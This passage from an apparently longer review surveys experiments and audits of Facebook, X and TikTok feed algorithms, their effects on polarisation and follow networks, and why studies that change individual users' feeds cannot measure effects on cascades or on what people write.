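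#### Facebook's emergency changes

While the experiments were under way, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to Science, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. A reader might therefore credit Facebook's ordinary ranking with a reduction that came from the emergency changes.

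The objection is serious for comparisons of what the two feeds contained. It matters less for attitudes, because random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds Facebook ran that autumn, and those feeds differed a lot. The experiment cannot establish that Facebook's usual ranking, in a quieter year, would also have had no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter when they warn that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing.

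### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between its algorithmic For You feed and a Following feed, which in 2023 was chronological. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore pay people to use one or the other without the company's cooperation. Their main sample had 4,965 active US users, who kept to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

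The algorithm substantially changed what people saw. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%, and the average post in the algorithmic feed had about four times as many reposts. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

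Switching the algorithm on also changed some opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all these questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could confidently rule out. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, and neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or partisanship.

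A likely explanation for the difference is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Afterwards, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even the first group's chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the second group's. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, which could also be why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had so little effect.

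That makes the experiment the most direct evidence that a deployed recommender changes the network itself. It is weaker evidence that a recommender divides a network into two camps, because the change went in one direction. Participants' rate of following liberal accounts did not change significantly. Opinions seemed to shift among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions mostly stayed the same. This might widen the gap between the parties, but the sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

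Another weakness in comparing switching on with switching off is that people chose their original feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference between the two results, but the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways. The result for switching on comes from only about 1,200 people, and the result for following from about 560 of them.

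### Changing hostility instead of agreement

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser-based tool used a large language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in people's feeds as they browsed. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the parties.

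Hostile posts can come from either side, so reducing them is different from reducing like-minded posts. In the Facebook experiment, cutting like-minded sources by a third lowered uncivil content only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%. If hostility makes people dislike the other party, that experiment barely changed the cause of the dislike. But the two studies also differ in platform, year and length, and a two-point shift measured over ten days may not last.

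### Do real recommenders favour the like-minded?

Nyhan and colleagues found that the median active US adult Facebook user in 2020 got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. These figures reflect people's choices of friends and pages as well as Facebook's recommendations. Audits hold those choices constant, which gives a better estimate of the recommender's effect.

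In the 2023 X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of political content from the other side. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Among posts by activists, however, the algorithm boosted those from the user's own side more strongly for both groups.

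*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of tweets in Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In February 2023, the researchers collected ten tweets from each feed for each of 806 US users and asked the users about every tweet. Tweets from the algorithmic feed were more partisan and more hostile to their writers' political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, users felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own, although these were immediate reactions to single tweets.

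Users rated the political tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. This feed was less hostile, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Feeds based on what people say they want could therefore be more like-minded than feeds based on predicted engagement. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A larger pool might contain civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

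#### What people reply to and what they repost

A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences led to press reports in August 2026 that X feeds its users "ragebait", posts that make them angry enough to respond. For the study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 US users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to judge which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, each post expressed, then correlated the values in posts with those the users said they held.

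Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. Among these posts, however, the algorithm tended to promote values that conflicted with the user's own.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
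| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the correlation for promoted values was again negative for Democrats, but slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and that an algorithm that weights replies heavily then shows them more such posts. They present this as a theory that still needs a causal test. The data on individual engagement are sparse, with 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

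The difference between replies and reposts may matter more for cascades than the difference between parties. People mostly reposted what matched their values, and a reply does not add to a cascade. A recommender that learns from replies could therefore fill Finn's feed with pro-tram articles that he would argue with but never repost. He would see more from the other side, with no increase in spread between the groups.

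The evidence is also relevant to the assumptions of the recommendation control model. X in 2023 and 2024 looks more like the steeper receiving filter at φ = 0, which delivers posts that users agree with and posts they strongly disagree with, than like a filter that favours the like-minded. The reposts look more like aligned posting than conflicting posting. At the start of the main experiment, this combination lets posts reach opponents, but the opponents do not share them. The comparison is loose because values are not the same as opinions, and someone can agree with a post's values but oppose its politics.

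X has since changed its ranking. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the company boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for friends' posts in July 2026, which cut ragebait "by [an] order of magnitude". If that is right, the audits describe a more quarrelsome feed than the current one. A feed that favours friends may well also show people more like-minded posts, since people tend to follow others who share their values.

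#### TikTok

TikTok's For You feed relies much less on who a user follows. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, using 323 automated accounts over 27 weeks. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Some neutral accounts skipped the first day. Language models classified the recommended videos that had transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

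Here the recommender showed both Democratic and Republican accounts more content from their own side than it showed neutral accounts, and the amount grew as the election approached. But the effect was uneven, as Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side than Republican accounts did.

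Most of the cross-party videos attacked the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3% respectively. Counting every video from the other side as healthy exposure to different views would hide this pattern.

Ibrahim and colleagues could not explain the asymmetry by likes, comments or other visible engagement, and they could not identify its cause. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels in the first stage belonged to office-holders, whereas the Republican ones were more often independent creators, and TikTok's recommender may have responded to that difference. The accounts were also only a week old and had watched only one side's videos on their first day. A person who also watches cooking and football videos would give the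 recommender a much weaker political signal.

These audits suggest that recommenders favour content that scores highly on their measure of engagement. Watching partisan videos on TikTok led to more recommendations from the same side, while users who replied to opponents on X probably saw more posts from the other side as a result.

### Why these experiments cannot measure cascades

The experiments all changed the feeds of individual users and left the rest of the network the same. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US in late 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of fewer than 12,000 of them, or about one in 20,000. If a cascade's sharers were a random sample of those users, a cascade with 1,000 sharers would include, on average, 0.05 people with an altered feed. Its size and its spread between groups would be practically the same however the treatment changed those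 people's behaviour.

An effect that is small for one person can also become large when it applies to everyone. In the earlier branching example, with eight followers and a 0.1 chance of sharing, the average cascade had five shares. Suppose a new feed raises that chance to 0.11. An experiment on individuals would find a 10% increase in sharing. If the whole platform adopted the feed, each share would lead to 0.88 further shares on average instead of 0.8, and the average cascade would grow by two-thirds, to 8.3 shares.

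The opposite can happen too. If an experiment shows a user more posts from opponents, the user may reshare some of them to followers whose feeds rank the reshares too low to appear. The experiment would then record more sharing across the divide even though the cascades went no further.

Experiments on individuals could still help estimate R_in and R_out in the branching formulas. Researchers could measure how often people with each feed reshare posts from their own side and from the other. They would need to count reshares separately, whereas Nyhan and colleagues combine them with comments in their measure of active engagement. Even then, the formulas would give only a forecast, which assumes that people keep writing the same posts.

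### When ranking changes what people write

Experiments that find little persuasion may not rule out serious harm to the platform as a whole. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026), Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn what to post, and that over time this changes the information available to everyone, including people whose own beliefs the ranking never shifts.

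An experiment that compares individuals on different feeds would miss the effect of ranking on what people write. Suppose 10% of posts are angry, and a ranked feed shows each angry post three times as often as any other. Angry posts then make up 25% of the ranked feed and 10% of a chronological one. Writers notice which posts do well, and angry posts rise to 20% of everything written. The ranked feed is now 43% angry and the chronological feed 20%, so the experiment would attribute 23 percentage points to ranking. The full effect is 33 points, because without ranking the feed would still be 10% angry.

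To change a writer's incentives, researchers would have to change her followers' feeds, not just her own. If they gave Ana a chronological feed, her followers would still see her posts through the usual ranking, and an angry post would still bring her more reactions than a calm one.

Clementson makes this case in a commentary, not an experiment. Milli and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own audit, since the chronological baseline contains posts by people who may have already learned what the algorithm promotes. The argument is plausible, but it is still unclear how much ranking has changed what people write.

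### A trial that assigns whole communities

A better test would give everyone in a community the same feed and randomly assign the feeds to communities. Towns or universities would be better choices than the tightly connected groups of users that software can find, provided that each had plenty of people on both sides of the divide and most of their links stayed local. In a polarised network, many of the groups found by software would lie on one side, and nothing can cross between opinion groups inside a community where everyone already agrees.

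Some towns would keep the existing ranking, and others would get one that favoured like-minded posts less. As in a fair simulation, both feeds would have to show the same number of posts. The trial would need to last for months. On X, seven weeks were enough to change whom people followed, but writers may take longer to adjust.

Before the trial, the researchers would sort users into opinion groups and keep those labels fixed, so that a change of opinion could not be mistaken for a change in spread. For each post that began in a town, they would record who saw it and who shared it. These records would give the size of the cascade, the number of sharers outside the post's original group and the number of people who saw the post but did not share it. The researchers would also track follow links between the groups, people's opinions and the content of new posts.

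Links that lead out of town would tend to make the treatment look weaker than it is, because longer cascades would often pass through places with a different feed. If 90% of each user's links were local and each share followed one of those links at random, a chain of five shares would have a 59% chance of staying in town.

The trial would also have to be enormous, because people in the same town resemble each other and see many of the same posts. With N users in towns of k users each, the effective number of independent users is about

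N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the variation between users that comes from differences between towns. With 200 towns of 10,000 users and a ρ of only 0.01, two million people would provide about as much information as 20,000 independent ones, slightly fewer than in the Facebook experiment. Effects on cascade size would be even harder to estimate, because a single viral post could dominate a town's average. The proportion of cascades that cross between groups would probably be a steadier measure.

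Researchers could separate the effect on individuals from the effect on the network by varying how many people in each town get the new feed. They might give it to a tenth of users in some towns, half in others and everyone in the rest. If people with the new feed shared the same posts equally often in all three groups of towns, the earlier, cheaper experiments on individuals would be a good guide to what happens when a platform changes its ranking. If they shared far more when everyone in town had it, those experiments would have missed much of the feed's effect.
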